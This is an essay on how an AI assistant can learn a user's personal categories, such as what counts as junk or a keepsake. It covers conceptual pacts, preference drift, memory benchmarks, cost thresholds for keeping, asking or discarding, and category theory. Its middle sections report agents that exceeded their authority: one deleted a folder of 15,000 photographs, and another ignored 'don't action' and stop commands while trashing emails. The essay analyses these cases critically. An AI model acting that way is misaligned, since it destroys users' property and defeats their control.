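The words Ruth uses for her preferences may change even if the preferences stay the same. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) studied how partners in conversation settle on a name for an object. They called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement about how to think of the object. People in different conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for a common object, but partners in the same conversation soon converged. In a picture-matching task, a pair who needed to distinguish several shoes might call one "the pennyloafer". They often kept that name even when it was the only shoe left and "shoe" would have been enough. With a new partner, speakers were more likely to go back to the simpler word.

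Suppose Ruth and her assistant call everything she is throwing out on moving day "junk", including paid bills. A few weeks later, while doing her tax return, she tells it to clear the junk off her desk. If the assistant keeps the moving-day meaning, it will throw away the electricity bill, the one thing there she needs. Later experiments found little evidence that names from a pact persist when the goal of the task changes, so Ruth probably won't expect the old meaning to carry over. The assistant should store the word with the person and the task, and check the meaning when either changes. Researchers still dispute how strongly pacts depend on the partner, but Owen never agreed to this one, so the assistant has no reason to apply it to him.

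### Why Ruth took the stub back out

The day after packing the ticket stub, Ruth takes it out of the moving box. She might have a new purpose for it, such as making an album for the friend who went to the concert with her. She might no longer care about the concert. Or she might have misread the date when she packed the stub and thought it was from a different concert. The assistant sees the same action in all three cases but should update differently in each.

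| Reason | Yesterday's choice | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose | Still valid for packing | Learn a separate rule for the album |
| Changed mind | Valid until today | Predict from the new choice and keep the old one with its date |
| Past mistake | Never valid | Remove it and recheck anything inferred from it |

The assistant may start throwing out other stubs if it interprets the album as a change of mind. If it interprets a mistake that way, it will look for a shift in Ruth's tastes that never happened. It could ask her, "Is that just for now, from now on, or was it in the wrong box?", which she can answer in a few words.

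Some memory systems for assistants separate the first two cases. In an example from *EvoMemState* (2026), a musician asks for futuristic electronic sounds. The system marks the musician's earlier sample library as superseded and their cultural interests as outside the scope of the request. The earlier preference stays in memory, but the system doesn't use it for this track. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) also notes that people update, correct or withdraw information about themselves.

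When a category is still forming, it can be unclear whether someone changed their mind or made a mistake. If Ruth threw away some postcards from colleagues before deciding that colleagues mattered, that fit her rule at the time but not her current one. In practice, the assistant needs to know whether she wants the postcards back.

### How fast to forget

The simplest way to handle a new purpose is to keep a separate model for each context, such as moving or taxes. Each model then has fewer examples to learn from, so a new one should start from what Ruth's other models have in common.

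A change of mind within one context needs a different method. One option is to discount old evidence. In the Bayesian calculation, the assistant raises the likelihood of each observation dᵢ to a power that shrinks with age:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × Π P(dᵢ | h)^wᵢ, where wᵢ = γ^aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the age of the observation in months and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.8, a choice from six months ago counts for 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of a new one.

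Suppose Ruth kept all eight ticket stubs she came across six months ago and now throws some away. The assistant uses the formula for stubs from "Starting from other people's categories", with a and b both set to 1. The table gives the assistant's probability that she will keep the next stub.

| Method | After one rejection | After three rejections |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | .82 | .69 |
| γ = 0.8 | .61 | .44 |
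| γ = 0.5 | .36 | .22 |
| Switch detection | .72 | .33 |

Without discounting, the assistant still predicts that Ruth will keep the next stub after she has rejected three in a row. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, it predicts another rejection after only one, although Ruth is inconsistent about stubs anyway.

The last row uses switch detection. The assistant starts with a 5% chance of a change, as it did when it weighed whether Ruth had started on her tax return, but here it would have to learn the new habit from scratch. The probability of three straight rejections is 1/10 × 2/11 × 3/12, or about .005, under the old habit and 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or .25, under a new one. The chance that she has changed rises to 21% after one rejection, 49% after two and 74% after three. The assistant weights the two habits' predictions by these chances, so it reacts only mildly to one rejection but strongly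 to three.

Discounting by age is especially unsuitable for keepsakes, because people seldom make decisions about them. If Ruth said a year ago that she wanted the mug, a γ of 0.8 reduces the weight of that choice to 7%, even though nothing suggests she has changed her mind. Switch detection leaves the old evidence at full strength until new choices conflict with it. It also lets the assistant keep the old model in case she returns to her earlier habit.

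After a switch, the assistant can ask Ruth to review the early decisions that conflict with the new rule. If she has sorted 300 photographs and the new rule would sort 12 of them differently, the assistant can show her just those 12. This helps only if she still has the photographs she rejected.

### Assistants that remember

Recent benchmarks test whether assistants with long-term memory keep up with such changes. In HorizonBench, a language model receives about six months of conversation with a simulated user and must choose which of five replies would suit that user now. In one example, a woman who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but doesn't say that her preference has changed.

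Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, answered 52.8% of 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. When the models erred on a changed preference, they picked the outdated one 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. The models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so a large part of the difficulty was finding and using any preference at all.

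On 200 questions about changed preferences, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence to those conversations in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Some of the changes are debatable. When three annotators saw the earlier preference and the conversation about the life event, a majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. Someone who starts a new job may not want shorter answers, and an assistant that assumes they do could annoy them.

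In *PersonaMem-v3*, GPT-5.5 with a text memory did best at tracking changed preferences, scoring 79.9%, but it relied on the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, also found that models had difficulty with preferences that drift.

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should ask before acting. Four simulated users each went through 99 sessions over four months, with five changes of preference. To score on a changed preference, an assistant had to choose correctly both before and after the change.

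| Memory | Right before and after a change | Right at work and in personal life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 21.8% |
| Three systems that search stored records | 10.8–15.0% | 19.9–22.2% |
| A running file of notes | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| The current preference, supplied directly | 98.3% | 99.5% |

The notes helped assistants follow changes over time but made them worse at separating contexts. One user asked an assistant to handle one task at a time in a personal session. The notes recorded this as a general rule, and with three of the four language models, the assistant then applied it at work, where the user wanted something else. Applying the move's meaning of "junk" to the tax return would be the same mistake. The models could nearly always select the right preference once they had it (last row).

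Searching the record also works poorly when a life event changes what somebody wants. In HorizonBench, a standard keyword search retrieved the conversation about the event for only 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. If Ruth once told her assistant that her grandparent had died, but didn't mention the mug, a search for "mug" would miss the conversation that explains why she now wants to keep it. *TransMem* (2026) addresses part of the problem by storing each change of preference as a record that links the old state to the new one. It also recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete what the system remembers. Ruth could then find an entry that still lists the mug as ordinary kitchenware and add the missing explanation herself.

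## Acting while the boundary is uncertain

Even with its records in order, the assistant will be unsure about many of the things in Ruth's drawers, and the removal van is coming on Friday. It can keep each thing, throw it away or ask her about it. The best choice depends on how likely she is to want the thing and on how bad each kind of mistake would be for her.

### Keep, ask or discard

Let p be the probability that Ruth would want a thing kept. Throwing away something she wanted costs L, keeping a piece of trash costs c, and asking costs q. If she always answers truthfully, a question prevents both mistakes, so the expected costs are

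- discard: pL
- keep: (1 − p)c
- ask: q

The assistant should choose the action with the smallest expected loss. Discarding is better than asking when p, the probability that the thing is a keepsake, is below q/L, and keeping is better than asking when p is above 1 − q/c. Suppose the loss is 1 for putting a piece of trash in the moving box (c), 0.2 for asking a question (q) and 500 for discarding a keepsake (L). The assistant should then discard things with p below 0.0004, keep things with p above 0.8, and ask about everything in between.

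If Ruth is on the phone and the penalty for a question is 2, the assistant should never ask, because the penalty for keeping a piece of trash is only 1. Keeping and discarding have the same expected penalty when p is c/(L + c), or about .002, so the assistant should keep anything that has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being wanted.

Horvitz derived a rule of this form in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Below one threshold it did nothing, above another it opened the calendar, and in between it asked the user. The thresholds could change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, for example, so the program should require a higher probability before opening one. If LookOut couldn't work out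 the day of the meeting, it could show the whole week instead. But its worst mistake was opening a window that the user had to close, whereas an assistant that throws things away can do much more harm.

The loss L also differs between things. With a threshold of 5 on personal value, Ruth had about a 2% chance of keeping the cable and the same chance of keeping the bill. If a new cable would cost her 10, the assistant should discard the old one without asking, because 2% is just within the cut-off of 0.2/10. If losing the bill would cost her 50 at tax time, the cut-off is .004, and the assistant should ask. Under a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 95% sure", it would discard both without asking. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models weighed the stakes and the user's effort before asking. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives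 in four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis.

### Ten thousand files

A small error rate is less reassuring when an assistant sorts a whole disk. If each of 10,000 files has a .001 chance of being one that Ruth wants, deleting them all would lose about 10 that she wanted, for a total penalty of 5,000. Keeping them all would carry a penalty of 9,990 for clutter. Asking about every file would carry a calculated penalty of only 2,000, so under the rule the assistant should ask 10,000 questions. Nobody would answer that many, and the penalty per question would soon rise above 0.2.

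The assistant would also need to know its own error rate very precisely. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4 in 10,000 of its discards are wrong, it would need a record of about 7,500 discards with no mistakes. No household will supply such a record for keepsakes. An assistant that puts p at .0003 is therefore relying mostly on its model being right, and the model may lack the rule Ruth is following.

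An assistant can make its questions less of a burden by timing them well. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to interrupting a person, taking up their time to answer, and waiting. In its model, several agents share one person, and each can search old records, get on with other work or submit a question. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the answer can arrive while it works. It can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. Ruth's assistant could ask about the postcards and carry on sorting cables. It could also save up its questions and ask them together. If the penalty is 0.15 for each interruption and 0.05 for each answer, ten questions asked separately add up to 2, but ten asked together add up to 0.65.

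### When the answer is wrong

So far, Ruth's answers have always been right. Suppose instead that 1% of them are wrong, perhaps because she is tired and has been saying "no" to everything, and that the assistant does whatever she says. Asking then costs

q + .01pL + .01(1 − p)c

A mistaken "no" about a keepsake does so much harm that, if 1% of answers are wrong, the assistant should ask only when p is between .0004 and .13. After Ruth packed the stub and the drawing, the mug had a .576 chance of being something she wanted. If her answers were always right, the assistant should ask about it. With 1% errors, asking has an expected loss of about 3.1, compared with about 0.4 for keeping the mug, so the assistant should pack it without asking.

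In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) work through a similar case. A simulated robot has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. The total penalty is 1 for a repair based on the right diagnosis and 11 for one based on the wrong diagnosis, and asking a question adds a penalty of 3. The robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for asking is 6, the cut-off falls to 24%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

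Pathak and Krishna gave six small open models these penalties and let them choose whether to ask. None adjusted how often it asked in the way the penalties required. Three asked every time, whatever the penalty for asking, and one asked in only 19–29% of cases even when that penalty was low. Larger models may do better, but a developer can avoid relying on the model's judgment by using measured error rates to calculate the cut-offs outside the model.

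### A box by the door

The assistant can also reduce the harm from its mistakes by putting things in a box by the door instead of in the bin, so Ruth can take back anything she wants. If she catches nine mistakes in ten before the box goes out, and taking a thing back requires almost no effort, L falls from 500 to 50.

| | Discarding is final (L = 500) | Discards go in the box (L = 50) |
|---|---|---|
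| Question costs 0.2, answers always right | discard below .0004, keep above .8 | discard below .004, keep above .8 |
| Question costs 0.2, 1% of answers wrong | discard below .0004, keep above .13 | discard below .004, keep above .53 |
| Question costs 2 | discard below .002, keep above | discard below .02, keep above |

Using the box changes every cut-off except the .8 in the first row. If Ruth's answers are always right, neither keeping nor asking can lose something she wants, so the choice between them doesn't depend on L. A recoverable discard makes it safer to ask her and act on her answer when that answer could be wrong.

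Catching nine mistakes in ten is optimistic for keepsakes. If Ruth looks at an old photograph at random times, about once a year, she has only an 8% chance of noticing it's gone within 30 days, a common limit for recovering deleted files. That lowers L only from 500 to about 460. Holding the photograph for a year would lower L to about 184, and holding it for five years would lower it to about 3. Storage is cheap enough to keep deleted photographs for years, but a box in a hallway is in the way after a week. For physical things, it helps more if Ruth looks through the box before it goes.

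A holding area must also make it possible to put things back as they were. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. If the assistant gives the mug to a charity shop, getting it back depends on the shop. In the paper's file experiments, restoring a saved copy also erased work done since the copy was made. If Ruth captions photographs after the assistant has sorted them, the assistant should be able to put one back without resetting the whole folder and erasing her captions.

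People can also disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi assigned 536 software tools to five classes of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft ratings with an AI's help, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 moved to a less reversible class.

### Leaving a thing where it is

An assistant that is tidying rather than clearing out can also leave an object alone. Collin and Ayub count "unplaced" as a correct outcome for some objects and test whether a system can learn which objects a user would leave unplaced. Their system, APOLLO, trains a small model from scratch on five earlier arrangements by one user in one room. For each new object, the model assigns a probability to every surface and to "unplaced". If the top two options are nearly tied, APOLLO passes the object to a language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

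| | All objects | Objects that belong on a surface | Objects to leave unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Small model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

The language model was better than the small model at choosing surfaces but worse at leaving objects alone, and it placed most of those it should have left unplaced. APOLLO scored between the two on both tasks. It sent 57% of the objects to the language model, yet its overall score was only one point above the small model's. In the most complicated rooms, its score on objects to leave unplaced fell to 38%.

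These percentages are weak evidence about real homes. Another language model, Gemma, generated the 30 users, who followed ten styles such as keeping everything within low reach or displaying almost nothing. Gemma's users left out so many objects that Collin and Ayub kept only a random 40% of those objects. The scores also weight all mistakes equally, so leaving a mug on the table counts as much as putting it in the wrong cupboard, though leaving it on the table would usually cause Ruth less trouble.

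"Unplaced" also has a narrower meaning in APOLLO than it would in Ruth's flat, because it covers only objects that don't belong in the arrangement. Uncertain cases go to the language model, which has no more access to Ruth's reasons than the small model does. An assistant in her home would need two labels, "she wants this left out" and "I don't know yet", because only the second calls for a question.

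### Fifteen years of photographs

Two incidents in February 2026 show the risk of letting an assistant act on a whole collection at once. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the first to 7 February. Venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. The agent then told him it had made a mistake. It had deleted a folder with 15 years of his wife's photographs, more than 15,000 of them according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

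In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore describes a screenshot of the agent's explanation. The agent said that while reorganising the photographs, its script had run a delete command on what it took for a "separate empty folder" but was the existing photo folder. Davidov similarly says that the agent accidentally deleted the folder while trying to rename it.

If that is right, the agent never classed the photographs as trash or as temporary Office files, and its idea of what to delete may have been sound. The failure was closer to a slip, but it depended on a proxy, since the script treated its own record of a folder as proof that the folder was empty. Counting the files just before deleting the folder would have exposed the error.

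The deletion bypassed the Trash, iCloud had already synced the change, and there was no Time Machine backup. Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he recovered the photographs. He was in time because the agent told him about the deletion immediately. If it hadn't, his wife might not have opened the folder until after the 30 days. The photographs were also hers, but he gave the permission ("Ready-made categories or the user's own" discusses whose wishes count in a shared home).

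### Everything older than 15 February

The second incident became public on 23 February. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been trying OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that this had worked for weeks. She then told the agent to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

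The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary to save space. Yue says the summary left out her instruction to wait. In the screenshot Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent sets out to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that isn't on its keep list. A later note in its commands reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue told it three times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and shut it down.

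The agent later reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. The claim that it deleted her entire inbox comes from Kate Crawford, a researcher whom Ahmed quotes in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026).

Most of this failure was about authority, since Yue hadn't agreed to any deletion. But the agent also chose what to delete by age, which is a poor cue for what people want to keep, as "How people decide what to keep and what to throw away" explains. Its cut-off was only about a week back, and few people would put the chance of wanting a ten-day-old email below .02, let alone below .0004. The keep list made matters worse because any email the agent hadn't considered counted as one to throw away.

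When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the instruction to wait, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That conflicts with Yue's explanation, but she had just repeated the instruction in her question. An agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, and the same caution applies to the script error in Davidov's case. The agent also said it had already written a "hard rule" into its memory to show its plan and get approval first, but an agent can ignore or lose a rule in its notes, like any other instruction.

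*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Agents ignored an instruction in 38 of them, and in 28 they lost one when compaction replaced earlier context with a summary. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction to the harm, it carried on as if nothing was wrong. In 40% of those that described whether the user could recover, some of the loss was permanent. People are more likely to post about disasters than near misses, so these shares don't show how often agents cause harm. The reports still suggest that a limit on deletion belongs in the software that carries out the commands, where a summary can't drop it.

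### Approving a description or a list

Davidov approved a description, "temporary Office files". Someone who hears such a phrase will probably picture a few typical examples and approve those, but the agent's command applies to an actual set of files that the user hasn't seen. If Ruth agrees that her assistant can throw out "the junk in the hall cupboard", and she wants 2% of the 300 things it selects, she has agreed to lose six things she wants without knowing which.

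Showing her the list would give her a chance to catch them, but only if the list records what the commands actually did, or would do, to the files. By the agent's account, the photographs disappeared in a different step from the one Davidov had approved, so an accurate list of the temporary Office files wouldn't have included them.

YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' file system, produces a list of this kind. It holds back every change an agent makes and shows the user which files the agent has added, altered, renamed or deleted. Only the user can make the changes permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect the results noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the harmful changes. With YoloFS, Davidov would have seen that a photo folder had been deleted in time to restore it. Yue's agent could have worked through her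 files without permanently deleting any, but YoloFS would not have protected her email.

Nobody reads a list of 10,000 files, so the assistant should rank them by p times L, which puts the likeliest and most harmful mistakes first. Suppose this puts nine of the ten wanted files among the first 200. If a glance at each file counts as a loss of 0.02, Ruth loses 4 to avoid losing 4,500. The ranking can fail when the assistant is confidently wrong. If it wrongly believes a folder is empty, that folder will come last, so the list should also show facts that don't depend on the assistant's beliefs, such as the number and type of files in each folder.

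### What caution costs

An assistant that keeps everything it isn't sure about will fill the new flat with trash. The formula uses the same c for every unwanted thing, but the first one hardly matters to Ruth, while the last one may mean she can't close the cupboard. If c rises to 20 as space runs out, the assistant should pack a thing without asking only when p is above .99, so it has to ask more questions as she runs out of time.

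Judging actions by whether they are reversible doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent sessions. Under this rule, the agents would have stopped to ask 1,904 times, nine more than under a simpler rule based only on whether an action read or changed something.

Frequent questions take up the person's time and also make their answers less reliable. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used AI agents said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The group is small, but Zhong and colleagues found automatic approval in 80 of their 290 reports. Carelessly approving a deletion is the more harmful kind of wrong answer. In the table, even 1% of wrong answers is enough to lower the point at which the assistant should stop asking and simply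 keep a thing, from .8 to .13.

Habitual approval can also mislead an assistant that learns from its user's choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than preference. If Ruth taps "yes" to 40 deletions in a minute, the assistant shouldn't record 40 examples of what she considers trash. It could give those approvals little weight, as it would examples she hadn't chosen. If she stopped to take back one photograph, it could give that choice much more weight.

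A standing rule can replace many questions. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* wrote rules such as never touching files outside a project folder. Ruth could tell the assistant never to throw away anything with handwriting on it. The rule would save her grandparent's envelopes without another question, but it would also save every old handwritten shopping list, even if she considers them trash.

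## Ready-made categories or the user's own

A file-sorting program needs categories before it has any information about the files' owner. In an example from Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, a user asks the company's Cowork agent to sort more than 180 scattered items "based on the contents inside of them". The agent makes five folders, for 19 screenshots, 53 photos, 18 videos, 24 documents and 75 code projects. It also deletes three empty "junk" files and four empty folders, and moves the backup folders into Documents.

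Folders like these are a default ontology, a ready-made set of categories that a system applies to every user unless told otherwise. The scheme keeps each code project together. But three of the five folders group items by format, although the request was to group them by contents, and those three hold 90 of the 189 items. Owen might have a screenshot of a concert ticket, a photo of the stage, a video of one song and his notes for a review. To him they are one job, but this scheme would put them in four folders. The junk files were empty, so deleting them was fairly safe. An empty folder is harder to judge, since someone may have made it for receipts that haven't arrived yet.

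### What a default is good for

With default categories, Ruth would get a usable desktop at once without giving any examples, and she wouldn't have to think up categories for files she may never open again. *The What and Why of Categories* illustrates the general point with doors. Without a category for them, people would have to discover how each new door works.

Familiar folders also help people share a space. Someone who borrows Ruth's laptop can find a picture in "Photos", but wouldn't think to look for one in a folder for colleagues she used to like.

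People can also inspect a folder scheme more easily than a set of learned weights. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal agent, the folders are the agent's list of topics, and the user can rename or rearrange them even when the agent isn't running. Ruth could inspect her own categories in the same way, so this is an advantage of visible folders, whether or not they are ready-made. A written criterion also lets anyone check the result. For example, *InfoOrgBench* (2026) gives agents instructions such as filing sentences from meeting summaries by meeting, then by section. Ruth has no such instructions for her keepsakes.

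### What a default hides

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications that shape people's lives, including the international list of diseases, the racial categories of apartheid South Africa and a catalogue of nursing work. They argue that every category inevitably favours one point of view and silences another. The nursing catalogue named work that hospital records had left out, such as using humour to help a patient. But once a task is in the records, managers can also monitor it.

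The arrangement of a desktop matters much less, but a folder called "Photos" also favours one point of view, that format is what matters. Bowker and Star pay particular attention to residual categories such as "other", which collect whatever a scheme's designers had no place for. One of the follow-up requests Anthropic suggests is to sort code by programming language and put "everything else in misc". Ruth's mug could easily end up in a similar category in a scheme for household objects, since it is kitchenware that she doesn't use in the kitchen.

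Applying a default can also destroy the evidence an assistant needs to learn the user's own categories. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, notes that folder hierarchies and version histories carry information about how their owner organises things, which similarity search ignores. *FileGram* (2026) proposes to personalise agents from what people do with their files, including how they reorganise them. If Owen's ticket and notes were together on his desktop, sorting them by format removes a clue to his purpose. An assistant should therefore record the old arrangement before tidying anything.

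### Whether leaving a default alone means agreeing with it

People often leave defaults alone whatever they think of them, so if Ruth kept the five folders for a year, a developer couldn't safely conclude that she liked them. In an experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. With no default, 79% chose to donate. When donating was the default, 82% stayed donors, and when not donating was the default, 42% became donors.

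In the group whose default was not to donate, 58% stayed non-donors. If the three groups were otherwise alike, no more than 21% would have chosen that without a default, so nearly two thirds of those who stayed non-donors kept an option they wouldn't have picked. In the group whose default was to donate, almost everyone who kept it would have chosen it anyway. Keeping the default was therefore good evidence of agreement only in the group whose default was to donate, and a researcher could learn this only by comparing both groups with people who had no default.

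Those choices were hypothetical, but Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found something similar with real money in 2001. An American company had begun automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan. Many of them kept both the default contribution and the default investment fund, a combination that few employees hired earlier had chosen.

Changing folders takes less thought than choosing a pension, but people may also care less about getting their folders right. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to be content with the folders or to want others. Suppose also that she will certainly leave them alone if she is content, and has an 80% chance of leaving them alone if she isn't. A year without changes then raises the probability that she is content only from 50% to about 56%.

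If Ruth filed new things in the folders herself, that would be stronger evidence, but even that habit could have come from the default. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring alignment by satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. To find out what Ruth thinks, the assistant could show her a few of her own files arranged in two ways, with neither preselected, and let her choose.

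### How free a boundary is

Ruth's categories may differ from the default without being mistaken, but that doesn't make every boundary equally good. Writers associated with the online forum LessWrong have argued for years about how free people are to draw category boundaries where they like.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries* imagines a factory where workers sort blue, furry, egg-shaped "bleggs" from smooth red cubes called "rubes". The factory wants bleggs because about 98% of them contain the metal vanadium. The other 2% look the same but contain palladium, as rubes do. A worker who finds one of these should put it in the rube bin but still expect it to glow in the dark, as nearly all bleggs do. Once the worker knows both facts, asking whether it is "really" a blegg adds nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that asking whether something belongs to a category stands in for some other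 question, which may differ between occasions. Similarly, "Is this trash?" can mean "Would Ruth miss it?" or "Can it go in the kitchen bin?" Ruth wouldn't miss her dead battery, but it can't go in the kitchen bin, so it is trash only in the first sense.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014; reading released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019) argues that the ancient Hebrews were not wrong to call whales fish, and would not have been wrong even if they had sequenced every sea creature's genome. Alexander imagines King Solomon with one ministry for water creatures and another for land animals, and it makes sense to assign whales to the first because it has the boats. One comment in a discussion of the essay, *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others*, concludes that a category can be more useful for one purpose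 and less useful for another.

Zack M. Davis accepts much of this in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*. "Water-dweller" is a good category for predicting that an unfamiliar animal has fins, but a bad one for predicting that it lays eggs. But Davis insists that a category must capture some statistical structure in the world, and that wanting a boundary somewhere doesn't create structure there. A political map can leave out mountains, but a map of mountains is worse if it omits Everest because the mapmaker's sister died there.

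Davis uses job titles to show how much information a label loses when it is applied too widely. Suppose a third of jobs have high pay and a grand title, and the rest have low pay and a modest one. The title then gives .918 bits of information about the pay. If employers also give grand titles to half of the low-paid jobs, the figure falls to about .252. The same calculation applies if Ruth wants two thirds of the files on a disk. A "junk" label that covered only the other third would give her .918 bits of information about whether she wanted a file. If it also covered half of the files she wants, it would give her about .252 bits.

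Davis objects to arbitrary categories but, in *unnatural categories are optimized for deception*, allows the choice of what to predict to depend on a person's values, and says that the data then determine the boundary. "Keepsake" meets that standard, even though goal-derived categories can look arbitrary because their members have so little in common. Knowing that something is one of Ruth's keepsakes helps to predict that she would mind losing it, wouldn't accept a replacement and would want it wrapped carefully.

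But the data don't always determine the threshold. In the invented ratings of personal value, Ruth's things fall into two clear groups, with none rated between 1 and 6. A thousand photographs would probably have no such gap, so where she stops keeping them depends on how much room she has and how much sorting she is willing to do. Davis concedes that boundaries are harder to place when things are spread out evenly. Ruth can therefore choose her purpose and much of her threshold, but she can't change the facts. If she calls a cable a spare when it is the only one that fits her camera, the assistant should point that out.

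Readers also objected in the comments that an unusual category deceives nobody if its user explains it openly. Davis replies that people could say the same of a liar whose rate of lying everyone knows. In either case, the words carry less information than they could. An assistant should therefore show what its "junk" covers, since most users will assume it means what they mean by the word.

### Whether the assistant needs to share Ruth's concepts

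Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that AI systems can't share people's values until they share the concepts people use to understand the world. Their 2023 study tests the idea formally. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only through buildings that she doesn't realise are unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the route will conclude that she likes fast food.

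Rane and colleagues tested this with mazes in which some walls had gaps that a traveller might not notice. When a traveller missed the gaps and so rarely reached the goal they preferred, a program that inferred only goals was confidently wrong about the preference. A program that also inferred whether the traveller understood the gaps got it right. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% got this case right, and 98% or 99% got each of the other three cases right. The researchers told the program in advance which feature a traveller might overlook, and a real home has far too many features for that. Still, the result is relevant to defaults. If Ruth doesn't know that Cowork will rearrange her folders on request, her not asking is no evidence of whether she likes them.

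*Concept Alignment* sets a goal of talking with AI systems as successfully as people talk with one another. That seems a reasonable standard for apples, since two people can understand each other even if one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one. It is too low for keepsakes, because Ruth and Owen can both speak good English and still keep different things from the same drawer.

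The assistant may also not need to share all of a person's concept. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, say that two collaborators need to agree only closely enough for the task. In their example, someone asks for a poster that is "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The designer adds bright colours and cartoons, but the client wanted less text and bolder shapes. If the client just says "too childish", the designer might fix the wrong thing. Subramonyam and colleagues therefore want systems to show which attributes they are treating as important, so that people can correct those directly. They support the idea with worked examples rather than an experiment. In Ruth's flat, the assistant would show her "keeping paper with pictures on it" before putting anything in the bin. She could then reply that the pictures don't matter, without having to define a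 keepsake.

### Preferences, reasons and the role of an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as the target of alignment. A preference, as economists use the word, only ranks one option above another. It leaves out the reasons, which often involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "helpful" or "beautiful", which both describe and evaluate. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each concept separately, weighs the results against each other where possible, and then decides. An assistant that knows only that Ruth chose the mug over the cable can't infer much about what she would do with a pebble, but it might be able to if it also knew that she chose the mug out of loyalty to her family.

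Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants and doesn't carry preferences from one context into another without good reason. It leaves hard choices to the person and respects other people's wishes. On this view, the default and Ruth's latest choice are both evidence of how to help her, but neither is decisive.

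The proposal leaves open who sets the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone affected should negotiate them, but nobody negotiated the five folders. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise a different objection, that negotiating with people who hold harmful values could end up endorsing those values. They want AI systems to pursue competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, they accept a wide range of legitimate values and let conventions and defaults vary. They worry mainly about values that damage whole societies, and keeping a chipped mug hardly raises that concern, so by their standard most of what Ruth keeps is up to her.

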